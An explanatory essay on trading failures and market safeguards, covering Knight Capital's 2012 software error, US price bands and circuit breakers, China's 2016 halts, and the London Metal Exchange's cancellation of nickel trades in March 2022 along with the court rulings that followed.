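Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its software to take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to one server that a technician had missed during the update.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to various exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that tracked the shares already bought or sold, so that the router would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

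The 2012 update was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the same on-off setting. The technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg instead of the new function. Because Power Peg had no counter attached, the server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty code, but they produced four million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and a short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

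Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. At the open, senior employees saw the position growing and could not tell where it came from. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

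The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the 154 stocks. The rules set a 30% threshold for events involving twenty or more securities, and most prices had not moved nearly that far. An unwanted trade at an ordinary price is not clearly erroneous under the rules, even if the program that made it has obviously failed.

### Does paying for a mistake make its owner careful?

Exchanges have good reason to let such trades stand. Knight chose its software, decided how to test it and earned the profits when it worked. Its trading partners could not inspect the software. The SEC thought that a written rule requiring a second person to check the update could have prevented the event. That check would have taken perhaps an hour. If exchanges refunded the losses whenever a program failed, firms would have less reason to make such checks, and their trading partners would have to guard against other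 people's bugs. The short sales at a cent in 2010 show how this can happen, since the firms that sent those orders got most of their money back.

Knight's own history is awkward for this argument. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real prices, and the firm bore a loss of nearly $7.5 million. It responded mainly by guarding against the same accident. It restricted the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added the test data to a checklist. But it did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did. Other firms may have become more careful after watching Knight lose $460 million. That effect, if it exists, would be the stronger one, but the SEC's order was about Knight and offers no evidence on other firms.

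Knight was also not the only one to lose money. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. An investor who happened to buy one of these shares that morning might have paid too much, while another sold at an unusually good price, though neither had been careless. Cancelling Knight's trades would not have helped an investor who bought from somebody else at the same inflated price, so this harm is a weaker argument for cancellation than it first seems.

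A larger danger was that Knight might fail. The SEC recorded "significant net capital problems", meaning problems with the liquid reserves that brokers must hold, and within a year Knight had merged with a rival, GETCO. When a firm cannot pay for its mistakes, other members of its clearing house may have to. The firm also has less incentive to prevent mistakes whose full cost it cannot pay. A company with $10,000 in assets that runs a purchasing agent capable of losing $1 million risks only 1% of the possible damage, so it will spend less on safety than if it had to cover the whole loss.

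This is mainly a reason to limit what a program can do before it trades, and only secondarily a reason to cancel trades afterwards. Undoing four million trades would have shifted Knight's loss onto thousands of counterparties, many of whom had presumably hedged or resold what they bought. A US rule already required brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit. Knight settled the SEC's charges for $12 million in the first case under that rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so a working limit would have been reached in roughly a second.

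## Automatic trading halts since 2010: the rules and whether they work

After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges put price bands around individual shares and reduced the size of the price fall that would halt the whole stock market. They hoped to prevent bad trades and so have fewer to cancel. Both controls have since been tested in real crashes. China tried its own halt rule in 2016 and dropped it after four trading days.

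### Price bands on a single share

The system for individual shares is called limit up–limit down (LULD). The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current numbers.

Two data processors collect prices from all the exchanges and calculate a reference price for each share, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. They keep each reference price for at least 30 seconds and change it only if the new one differs by at least 1%. The price bands lie a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. For shares over $3, the percentage is 5% for roughly the thousand largest companies and the most heavily traded funds, and 10% for almost everything else. Cheaper shares have wider bands. The 5% bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day, when many investors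 trade.

Suppose a large company's shares have a reference price of $25, which puts the bands at $23.75 and $26.25. A fund sells heavily and uses up every bid at $23.75 or above. The next buyer will pay only $23.50, but no exchange may let the shares trade below $23.75, so the remaining sellers have to wait at that price. The stock is now in a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on. Otherwise the company's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies everywhere. Under the LULD Plan, the exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes.

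During the pause the exchange collects orders, then reopens trading in the share with an auction in which everyone trades at one price. If the company has just lost a big contract, that price might be $23.20. The new bands would run from $22.04 to $24.36, so the share could go on falling, but more slowly than it would without bands. If the price had dropped only because the fund sold too fast, buyers who noticed the pause might bring the auction price back to $24.80.

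In 2025 shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, and about one in nine led to a pause. In the rest, somebody bought the shares or withdrew the order within 15 seconds. The median day had 37 pauses, mostly in smaller companies.

The benefits of the bands are less clear. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges cite studies showing that the bands dampen volatility. But an evaluation of the trial, summarised in the SEC's *White Papers*, found no sign that clearly erroneous trades had become rarer, although preventing them was one of the main aims.

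### Stopping the whole market

Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500 index. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all American shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3.25 p.m.

Exchanges settled on these numbers after several attempts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, describes the earlier attempts. The Dow Jones average lost 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A year later, exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if it fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. In 1996 they cut the halts to 30 and 60 minutes because their systems could by then handle large imbalances more quickly.

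Exchanges first used the rule on 27 October 1997, after raising the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. The Dow reached the first threshold at 2.36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3.06, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day, with prices down only about 7%. Many concluded afterwards that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early closure may have added to the selling. Exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. The 2010 crash, a fall of roughly 9%, did not quite reach the first of these, and in 2012 the exchanges moved to the present levels.

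### Why a halt might calm a market, or hasten the fall

*Critical Market Crashes*, a study of how crashes develop, gives the usual argument for halts. A halt gives brokers time to reach their clients, who can send new instructions or more collateral. A trader who has the money but needs ten minutes to move it can meet a margin call and avoid a forced sale. People can also check whether a rumour is true, and buyers who were not watching the market can come in before the price falls further.

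But a halt also prevents traders from selling. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a model of how traders might respond to that risk. Suppose a fund must raise cash today by selling 10,000 shares, and would normally spread the sale over the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. The index has fallen 6%, and a halt at 7% could leave the fund with half its shares unsold, so it sells everything now. Other funds in the same position do the same, and together they push the fall to 7%, which triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. It can happen without panic or bad news if traders would rather sell at a poor price than risk being unable to sell at all.

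*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) traces a similar effect to borrowing. Suppose an optimistic investor with $100 of her own borrows another $100 and holds $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can keep the loan safe by selling a little whenever the price drops. During a halt she can't sell, and a fall of more than half before the market reopens would leave her unable to repay. She therefore has to sell enough shares to pay off the loan before the halt begins, and the buyers are more pessimistic investors who want a lower price. Because everyone expects these sales, the price starts to drop and swing more sharply as it nears the threshold, which makes the halt more likely.

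The model predicts a burst of trading just before a halt, and the market data Chen and colleagues examined fit this prediction. In the model, halts can leave investors as a group better or worse off. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also found that a halt rule tends to lower share prices and make them more volatile.

The magnet effect is hard to measure because price falls often accelerate on bad days anyway, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the threshold. Results also differ between types of control. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that daily limits on individual Chinese share prices calm trading near the limit, the opposite of a magnet effect. These limits let trading continue at permitted prices, so traders may have less reason to rush than they do before a halt.

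### 24 August 2015: 1,278 pauses

The first serious test of the new price bands came on a Monday morning in August 2015. SPY, the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close, according to the summary of an SEC research note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. It was down 7.8% by 9.35 am, and five minutes later it had risen above its opening price.

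Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs, an average of more than three each. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they often could not tell which was cheaper. The New York Stock Exchange opened trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9.35 that morning it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The number of ETF shares available near the best prices was more than 90% lower than in the opening minutes of a normal day.

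The pauses then made it harder to correct a wrong price. Nobody could buy an underpriced fund while it was paused, and the price bands limit rises as well as falls. A fund worth $50 that reopened at $35 could climb only to $38.50 before it reached a 10% band and risked another pause. A trader who bought the fund and hedged by selling its holdings short could also find trading paused on either side of the hedge.

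*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, found that the pauses followed a spike in trading volume and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. This shows that the bands did not start the trouble. The study explains which funds paused, but does not establish whether investors would have lost less without the pauses.

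The market-wide halt never started, although it probably should have. The S&P 500 officially fell by no more than 5.2%, because its publisher used Friday's closing price for every New York-listed share that had not yet started trading there. At the prices people were paying, SPY's holdings had fallen by 8%, past the 7% threshold for a halt.

### China, January 2016

China's market-wide halt rule took effect at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index reached both thresholds on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on Thursday, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

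China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that another small drop would stop trading until the next day, as it had in the United States in 1997. Later in 2016, a committee advising the SEC proposed raising the American threshold from 7% to 10%, citing evidence that selling in China had intensified as traders tried to finish before the market closed.

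In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days, including how trouble spread between two classes of Chinese shares. They conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. Individual investors do much of the trading in China, so the findings may not apply to markets where professionals dominate.

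*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few shares that were rising during the collapse. Each had a maximum price for the day, and traders rushed to buy before the share reached it. By one measure, this rush was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of a halt. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the approaching halt made buyers hurry as well as sellers.

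Four halts in one week are still limited evidence. Prices were falling before the rule had any effect, and nobody can know what would have happened that week without it. The case against China's particular thresholds is stronger than the case against halts in general.

### March 2020

Covid-19 tested the American thresholds in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days that month, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes.

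| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts worked well. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Coordination between markets was slower. CME, the futures exchange, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and all of those trades stood. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun.

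The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices swung less soon after each reopening, and trading volume in the auctions held up. The group also found no magnet effect, meaning that the thresholds did not draw prices towards them. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then turned back without reaching a threshold, and on 16 March it stopped short of the 13% threshold. The index also kept falling after all four halts, which the group took as a sign that prices were heading for a level unrelated to the thresholds.

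That is a weak test of the magnet effect, because a threshold could speed up a fall even if the index doesn't reach it every time. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had fallen to their own limit overnight. On 16 March the market was open for one second before the halt, which left no time for a rush. Traders had a long time to react to the approaching threshold only on 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours before the halt. The group also had an interest in the answer, since its members included the exchanges that wrote the rules and some of the largest trading firms.

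*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares how trading changed around the halts with how it changed in a comparison group. Immediately after reopening, volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. But volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts were stabilising overall. It is probably the best evidence for halts from that month, because it shows buyers returning, as halts are meant to make them do.

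Hui Chen, the economist behind the borrowing model, was less convinced. In an interview with MIT Sloan, his business school, he asked whether the market needed so many pauses during "a major fundamental shock". The pandemic had made companies less valuable, and a 15-minute halt could not change that. A halt can help more in a crash like the one in 2010, which came largely from a shortage of buyers.

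### Would a pause help software?

The flash crash provides the clearest evidence that a pause can work even when people have no time to think. CME stopped trading for five seconds, which was too short for anyone to read the news or telephone a client, yet prices began to recover afterwards. A pause that short can interrupt a chain in which each sale sets off another, and it gives buy orders time to accumulate. However, this is a single case, and the selling might have run out anyway.

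Other benefits do depend on people. An investor can use 15 minutes to decide that a frightening headline is wrong, but a program whose data and instructions have not changed will probably place the same order again. A halt could still help if it lasts long enough for the program's owner to hear about the problem and switch the program off. Exchanges shortened their halts in 1996 as their technology improved. An operator dealing with fast software might be tempted to do the same, which would take away the time the owner needs.

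Software can calculate a margin call at once, but delivering the collateral may take longer because the money may have to pass through a bank and a person may have to approve a large transfer. A useful halt has to last longer than the slowest of these steps, however quickly the traders can act.

A halt also brings buyers back only if there are buyers elsewhere. The new rules for overnight trading reflect this. From April to June 2026, overnight trading through brokers and banks made up only 0.8% of total trading, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

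The overnight bands stay fixed instead of following the price. According to the SEC, the lower band is 20% below the day's closing price or the last sale before 7.45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closed at $60 and its last sale before 7.45 p.m. was at $66, it could trade overnight between $48 and $79.20.

A share price that reaches a band at night does not trigger an automatic pause. The exchanges told the SEC that they expected too few traders to be awake for a proper reopening auction. A company's main exchange can still halt trading in its shares, but the halt then lasts until the night session ends. The exchanges plan to study the results in 2027 and to replace the fixed bands with moving ones.

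A marketplace for AI agents might have enough participants for an auction to work at any hour, but they would also need to disagree about the price. If most of the agents run on the same model and read the same data, more sell orders may just build up during a pause.

The magnet effect should carry over to software more easily than most of the benefits of halts. The investors in Chen's model act early because they calculate what they would lose in a halt, not because they panic, and a program can calculate and act faster and more exactly than a person. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* describes one study of the Tehran stock exchange which found that institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did, so the effect isn't only a result of amateurs' mistakes.

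Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, suggest triggering a halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. In their analysis, this reduces the extra volatility that halts cause. Traders would no longer have a fixed price to race towards, but a program can track volatility about as easily as price and might learn to act ahead of that trigger too.

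## Nickel, March 2022: how the London Metal Exchange came to cancel a morning's trades

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had automatic price bands on nickel in March 2022, but its staff turned them off during a price surge. Over the next 79 minutes nickel rose from about $60,000 a tonne to $101,365. The exchange halted nickel trading two hours later and then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Prices here are per tonne for delivery in three months, and times are London time.

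### Short positions the exchange could not see

Nickel producers often sell futures to protect themselves against falling prices. By early 2022 four traders had each sold between 78,000 and 144,000 tonnes, according to a review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, published with the London Metal Exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023). Two of these short positions were large compared with their owners' financial resources. Home (2023), a Reuters columnist, noted that LME warehouses held only about 80,000 tonnes when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and that more than half of it was already awaiting removal.

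The best-known short was Tsingshan, a Chinese company that produced a lot of nickel, but none pure enough to deliver under an LME contract. This made LME futures an imperfect hedge for it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a producer of low-grade nickel sells 10,000 tonnes of LME futures at $25,000 a tonne. If the LME price doubles, the producer loses $250 million on the futures and has to find the money for margin. If the price of its own product has risen by only $2,000 a tonne, 10,000 tonnes of it are worth only $20 million more, and the producer may not have sold them yet.

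Many producers sold through private contracts with a bank or broker instead of on the exchange. A broker that had agreed to buy a producer's nickel could offset the risk by selling futures on the LME. If the producer then stopped paying margin, the broker still lost money on those futures whenever the price rose, and the producer might never cover the loss. The broker's safest course was to buy the futures back. Between 4 and 8 March, LME members trading on their own accounts did 46% of the buying, and five members with heavy exposure to the largest shorts did more than half of that.

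Only two of the ten largest short positions were entirely on the exchange, while three were entirely off it and five were split. One holder had spread its position across twelve brokers, much as the Hunts had done with silver. Home reported that LME managers admitted that when they saw a large position on the exchange, they had tended to assume it was the holder's entire position. Still, the LME had reason to find out more after Bloomberg wrote about large nickel shorts on 14 February, and it could ask its members to explain big positions.

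### Record margin calls

On Friday 4 March nickel rose 7.4%, while aluminium, which Russia also exports, barely moved. Smaller producers and traders had begun buying back their short positions, and few people wanted to sell to them. The day's price moves generated $3.5 billion in margin calls, about three and a half times the usual amount.

On Monday the market opened at 1 a.m. at just under $30,000. By 7 a.m. shorts had bought back only about 7,800 tonnes, a small amount by past standards, but the price was up 21%. Each rise brought new margin calls, which pushed more shorts into buying. Not all buyers were under this pressure. One financial firm that had held no significant nickel position bought about 12,000 tonnes, or 13% of the day's net buying. The price finished at $50,300, up 69%. In the previous twenty years, nickel had never risen more than 14% in a day.

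LME Clear, the exchange's clearing house, demanded $5.1 billion in margin that morning. Four members missed the 9 a.m. deadline, and one still had not paid by evening. Prices moved so fast that some margin calls were out of date before they fell due. Nickel dropped from $46,850 to $40,850 between 1.14 and 1.37 p.m., for example. LME Clear stopped making calls during the afternoon, partly because a manager feared they were adding to the stress, and collected the rest overnight. Members paid nearly $16 billion over the two trading days.

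The LME's Special Committee, which could intervene in emergencies, met at 4 p.m. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025), in which the UK regulator fined the exchange, describes the discussion. Some exchange members had asked for a price limit. The committee worried that a limit might block a genuine change in value and would be technically difficult, and most of those present expected the price to fall anyway. The committee chose to cap the premium on metal for almost immediate delivery. This guarded against a shortage of metal for delivery but did not limit the three-month price, which was the one out of control.

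An hour later a board member emailed colleagues to ask why nickel had risen 66% and aluminium had fallen 3%, even though Russia produced large amounts of both. Two managers replied, correctly, that most of the rise came from short sellers buying back their positions, but the exchange did not act on this.

A market is disorderly when its prices no longer have a rational relation to each other or to the goods traded. The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, believed on Monday that the market was still orderly, because fear of sanctions on Russia could explain the price, as Males (2024) recounts for the Court of Appeal in *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor*. The LME later decided which trades to let stand on the basis of that belief.

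### Price bands as a filter for mistakes

The LME had two price bands on nickel. The dynamic band rejected any order priced too far from the latest price, with a limit of $470 at its widest setting. The static band limited total price movement over a longer period and was five times as wide, at $2,350. It was so wide that it had never blocked trading in any metal before 7 March, and the LME had never told the market that it existed.

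UK rules required controls such as the LME's price bands to restrain sudden price movements, whatever their cause. But the LME had trained the staff who ran the bands to look for typing errors and faulty programs. When the bands blocked orders that traders intended to place, staff saw the bands as the problem. Staff had been suspending the bands in volatile markets since at least March 2021. In October 2021, an internal report warned that this left the exchange open to erroneous trades, but the practice continued.

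Asking traders whether an order is intentional catches typing errors such as an extra zero. It catches little in a short squeeze, because almost every order is intentional, including those from buyers who would pay nearly anything to get out of a position. A program told to close a position at any price would also confirm its order.

The static band first blocked orders in the early hours of Monday. Staff in Hong Kong, who watched the market overnight, widened it four times in quick succession, to $6,000. Shanghai's futures exchange had just halted its nickel contract after a 12% rise, and the Hong Kong team asked colleagues in London whether the LME should consider a halt too. One replied, "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe". The London staff also agreed that it would be reasonable to suspend the bands, and they suspended and restored them several times during the day.

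### The morning of 8 March

In the handover email that evening, London staff warned Hong Kong that "it could happen all over again on most metals" and explained how London had suspended the bands. They did not mention that senior managers had discussed a price limit or a halt, or ask anyone to phone if nickel kept rising.

Shortly after midnight, Bloomberg reported that an LME member had missed margin calls of hundreds of millions of dollars. Trading opened at 1 a.m. at about $50,000, and the price began climbing an hour later. The Hong Kong team sent alerts at 1.22, 2.54 and 4.42 to mailboxes that nobody read at night. At 3.38 it widened the dynamic band to $540 and suggested adding an even wider setting so that staff would not have to suspend the bands. Meanwhile, traders were calling and writing to complain that the system was rejecting their orders.

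At 4.49, with the price at $60,000, the team suspended both bands. It regarded this as normal practice and phoned no one, though it emailed managers in London 15 minutes later. Nickel had reached $70,000 by 5.44 and peaked at $101,365 at 6.08. Two consecutive trades, eight seconds apart, differed by $5,300.

By 4.49 the price had already risen 20% that night despite the bands, but the static band had limited the rise to $6,000 an hour. At that rate the price would have gained about $8,000 in the 79 minutes before the peak, instead of more than $41,000. The shorts would still have needed to buy, but the emergency would have been smaller when the exchange's managers woke.

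The peak depended largely on two firms, which had been doing most of the buying to close short positions. When both stopped as the price crossed $100,000, it fell to about $80,000 in seven minutes. Over the whole morning, traders with short positions bought back a net 8,400 tonnes, less than on Monday, although the price moved more. The $100,000 price is therefore unlikely to have reflected a broad judgment of what nickel was worth.

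Chamberlain woke at about 5.30 and by 5.50 had decided that the market was disorderly. At 6.07 a board member told colleagues that one member firm would default if LME Clear demanded margin at these prices, and that the exchange should suspend trading at once, or at least before the 9 a.m. deadline. A draft notice followed at 6.55, with a proposal to suspend trading if the price was still up 20% at 7.30.

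At 7.24 a.m. LME Clear's head of market risk circulated a forecast that, at a price of about $80,000, members would owe another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. This was more than they had paid over the previous two trading days combined. The clearing house expected at least five members to default, and Chamberlain thought four others were at risk. Executives confirmed the suspension at a 7.30 meeting, and trading stopped at 8.15.

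Trading therefore continued for nearly two and a half hours after the chief executive concluded that prices no longer made sense. The executives were working towards the margin deadline, but traders at 7 a.m. could not have known that. A short halt at 5.50 would have come before the peak and left far fewer trades to argue about.

### Four options at nine o'clock

At 9 a.m. Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met remotely to decide what to do with the morning's trades. He had the final say on the trades and Adrian Farnham, the chief executive of LME Clear, decided how much margin to collect, but neither could sensibly decide without the other.

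They first considered following the normal procedure, which was to let the trades stand and collect margin at the new prices. This meant making the $19.75 billion call. If members with large short positions defaulted, LME Clear would have to buy nickel to close them, which could raise the price and cause further defaults. Farnham called this a "death spiral". The spiral could not have begun while the market was closed, but LME Clear would have faced it at reopening. Everyone who spoke rejected the option.

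The second possibility was to let the trades stand but calculate margin from Monday's official closing price of $48,078. The extra margin would have been far smaller. Males puts it at $570 million, while two High Court judges, Swift and Bright (2023), put it at $750 million in *Elliott Associates L.P. and Jane Street Global Trading v London Metal Exchange*. The morning's buyers would have owed much of it. Someone who had bought 600 tonnes at $90,000 a tonne would have owed about $25 million at once.

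Farnham refused because LME Clear would have held too little collateral. If a member with an old short position had defaulted and nickel had reopened at $80,000 a tonne, LME Clear would have had to buy at that price after collecting variation margin, the part that tracks price changes, only up to $48,078. The gap of nearly $32,000 a tonne would have far exceeded the initial margin it normally held. He also thought even the smaller call might cause defaults, because it would have come straight after two days of record payments.

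Others at the meeting raised a weaker objection, that it would be inconsistent to enforce trades at prices the exchange considered meaningless. An exchange can hold two parties to a bad price without anyone else using that price to value their holdings, and American exchanges had enforced many trades at bad prices in 2010.

Farnham's concern about collateral was more serious, but cancellation did not fully resolve it either. The older short positions remained, and LME Clear kept valuing them at $48,078 while the market was closed. Cancellation removed the new contracts at up to $100,000 and the prices at which the clearing house would otherwise have felt obliged to collect margin. The Court of Appeal later found the refusal of this alternative rational, but it was the one alternative that deserved a longer look. The estimate of its cost arrived at 9.47, about five minutes before the meeting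 ended.

A third option was to keep the trades but change their prices. The executives rejected it as unfair, because the parties might never have traded at the new price. A firm that had sold at $90,000 might not have wanted to sell at $48,078, and would then have been worse off than if the exchange had cancelled its sale.

The remaining option was to cancel the trades, which returned everyone to their positions at the end of Monday. It also allowed LME Clear to use Monday's closing price without leaving trades at higher prices in place. Members met the resulting margin call without a default. The LME announced the decision at 12.05 p.m.

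The executives still had limited time after they stopped the nickel market, because trading in copper, aluminium and other metals continued and LME Clear collected margin on all of a member's metals together. Swift and Bright thought delay would have been dangerous, because a firm about to default on nickel could have kept making deals in other metals with people who did not know its position.

### Why the line fell at midnight

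Nobody at the meeting could identify a moment that morning when trading had become disorderly. Chamberlain therefore went back to the last point when he believed the market was orderly, Monday's close. The electronic platform opened at 1 a.m., but members could also trade by telephone at any hour, so the LME cancelled all nickel trades from midnight.

Cancelling the whole morning's trades was simple, and nobody could accuse the exchange of choosing a cutoff time to suit a particular trader. But it also cancelled some fairly ordinary trades, because for the first hour nickel traded at around $50,000, almost exactly where it had closed the night before.

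In 2010 the American exchanges cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from an earlier price. A similar rule would have preserved the LME's early trades, but it would not have solved the margin problem, because some of the surviving trades would still have been at very high prices. A later cut-off time would not have solved it either. If the LME had kept all trades up to 4.49, when staff suspended the price bands, the last valid price would have been about $60,000. If margin rises in proportion to price, the margin call would have been roughly $7 billion, about as much as LME Clear had demanded during all of Monday.

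Monday's trading may not have been orderly either. The same squeeze drove prices on both days. Two managers had explained the squeeze by email on Monday evening, and that afternoon a board member had told the Treasury that the metals markets were in "total disarray". A cut-off at Friday's close would have been easier to defend on economic grounds, but it would have cancelled a full day's trades on which members had already paid billions in margin, and many of those who made them would have hedged or resold since. Monday's close was probably the only cut-off that avoided a ruinous margin call without reopening a finished day. That practical reason is a better justification than the claim that the market was orderly until midnight.

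### Who gained and who lost

The $12 billion figure is the value of the metal in the cancelled trades, which the Financial Conduct Authority puts at $13.4 billion. Nobody lost that much, and whatever a seller lost when a trade was cancelled, the buyer avoided paying.

The cancellation most clearly hurt those who had sold at high prices. Elliott, an investment firm, expected nickel to rise and in 2021 bought options to buy it at between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne. With an option at $25,000, it could sell at $80,000 and make $55,000 a tonne, before the cost of the option. At Monday's closing price, the same option was worth about $23,000 a tonne. Elliott and Jane Street, a trading firm, sued unsuccessfully over lost profits that they put at $456 million and $15 million respectively.

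Elliott and Jane Street sold to make a profit, but their sales also helped the market, because without sellers the shorts would have had to bid even higher. Traders who see such sales cancelled have less reason to sell into the next squeeze. The 2010 cancellations similarly gave buyers of cheap funds less reason to step in again.

The buyers no longer had to pay up to $100,000 for nickel, but those who had bought to close short positions got the positions back and were again exposed to any further rise. A firm that had closed its short position on Monday at around $50,000, as a prudent firm might, kept its loss, while one that had waited until Tuesday and paid $90,000 had its purchase cancelled.

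Firms that made no trades that morning probably benefited most. Anyone still short, and the brokers liable for their positions, avoided paying a share of the $19.75 billion margin call. Tsingshan also gained time, and its banks agreed to support it before nickel trading resumed on 16 March. LME Clear avoided defaults that could have cost it and its other members money.

The exchange therefore had an interest in the outcome, as the silver exchanges' governors had in 1980. Several members facing margin calls also contacted its executives that morning, and at 6.30 one urged the LME to cancel the trades and go back to Monday's close. The LME did not ask the sellers for their views. The courts accepted that there was too little time to consult them, and that the decision was meant to protect the market as a whole. Preventing a chain of defaults was a good reason to act, but it does not explain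 why the sellers should bear so much of the cost.

### Who was on duty, and who could turn the control off

From 1 a.m. until 7.30 a.m., two people in Hong Kong usually supervised the market, and sometimes only one. They had telephone numbers for managers in London but little guidance on when to call. The LME's procedures required them to report anything that might justify a halt, but nobody had taught them that an extreme price could be a sign of disorder even when every computer was working properly. Senior managers had told the regulator on Monday night that they might have to suspend nickel trading, but the night staff did not know this.

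Staff needed approval under a written "Kill Switch Procedure" to stop the electronic market, but they needed none to suspend the price bands that protected it. Because of a technical limitation, they could not suspend the narrow band without suspending the wide one too. It would be safer to let whoever is on duty pause trading for a few minutes, and to let only a senior manager loosen or remove a limit. An unnecessary pause does some harm, but it is much easier to put right than seven hours of trades.

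Senior managers had no alarm to alert them that the bands were off, so the executives who met at 9 a.m. discussed the price surge without knowing this. They found out around 9 March. Males concluded that knowing would not have changed the decision, since the market was disorderly either way. But they would have known that the exchange's own action caused part of the surge, which matters when deciding who should pay for it.

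The LME had no reliable record of its price bands' settings. Staff had to reconstruct afterwards when they had widened, suspended and restored the bands, and the exchange warned the regulator that the resulting table might not be exact. Swift and Bright found that nobody had taken formal notes of the morning's meetings, so the reasons for cancelling $12 billion of trades are recorded mainly in witness statements written later.

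A marketplace where AI agents trade around the clock would have such a shift every night. An alert sent only to an inbox is of little use there. If nobody responds within a few minutes, the system could automatically halt trading until someone does.

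## After the nickel cancellation: the courts, the regulator and the cost to trust

The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled the nickel trades of 8 March 2022 under a one-sentence power in its rulebook. English judges found the cancellation lawful, and the UK regulator later fined the LME for the weak controls that had let the crisis grow. Nickel trading fell by about half and took around two years to recover.

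### What the law required

MiFID II, a 2014 EU law on financial markets that the UK kept after leaving the EU, set the legal test. Article 48(5) requires an exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves significantly in a short time, and to be able to cancel, vary or correct any transaction "in exceptional cases". The LME therefore had to have the power to cancel trades, and could only choose when to use it.

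The LME put both powers into rule 22.1. The rule implements Article 48(5), and both sides in the litigation accepted that, like the article, it allows the LME to cancel or change trades only in exceptional cases. Its wording is much broader, allowing this "where the Exchange considers it appropriate". The Court of Appeal treated halting and cancelling as separate decisions in *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024). A price move that justifies a halt may not be exceptional enough to justify cancelling trades.

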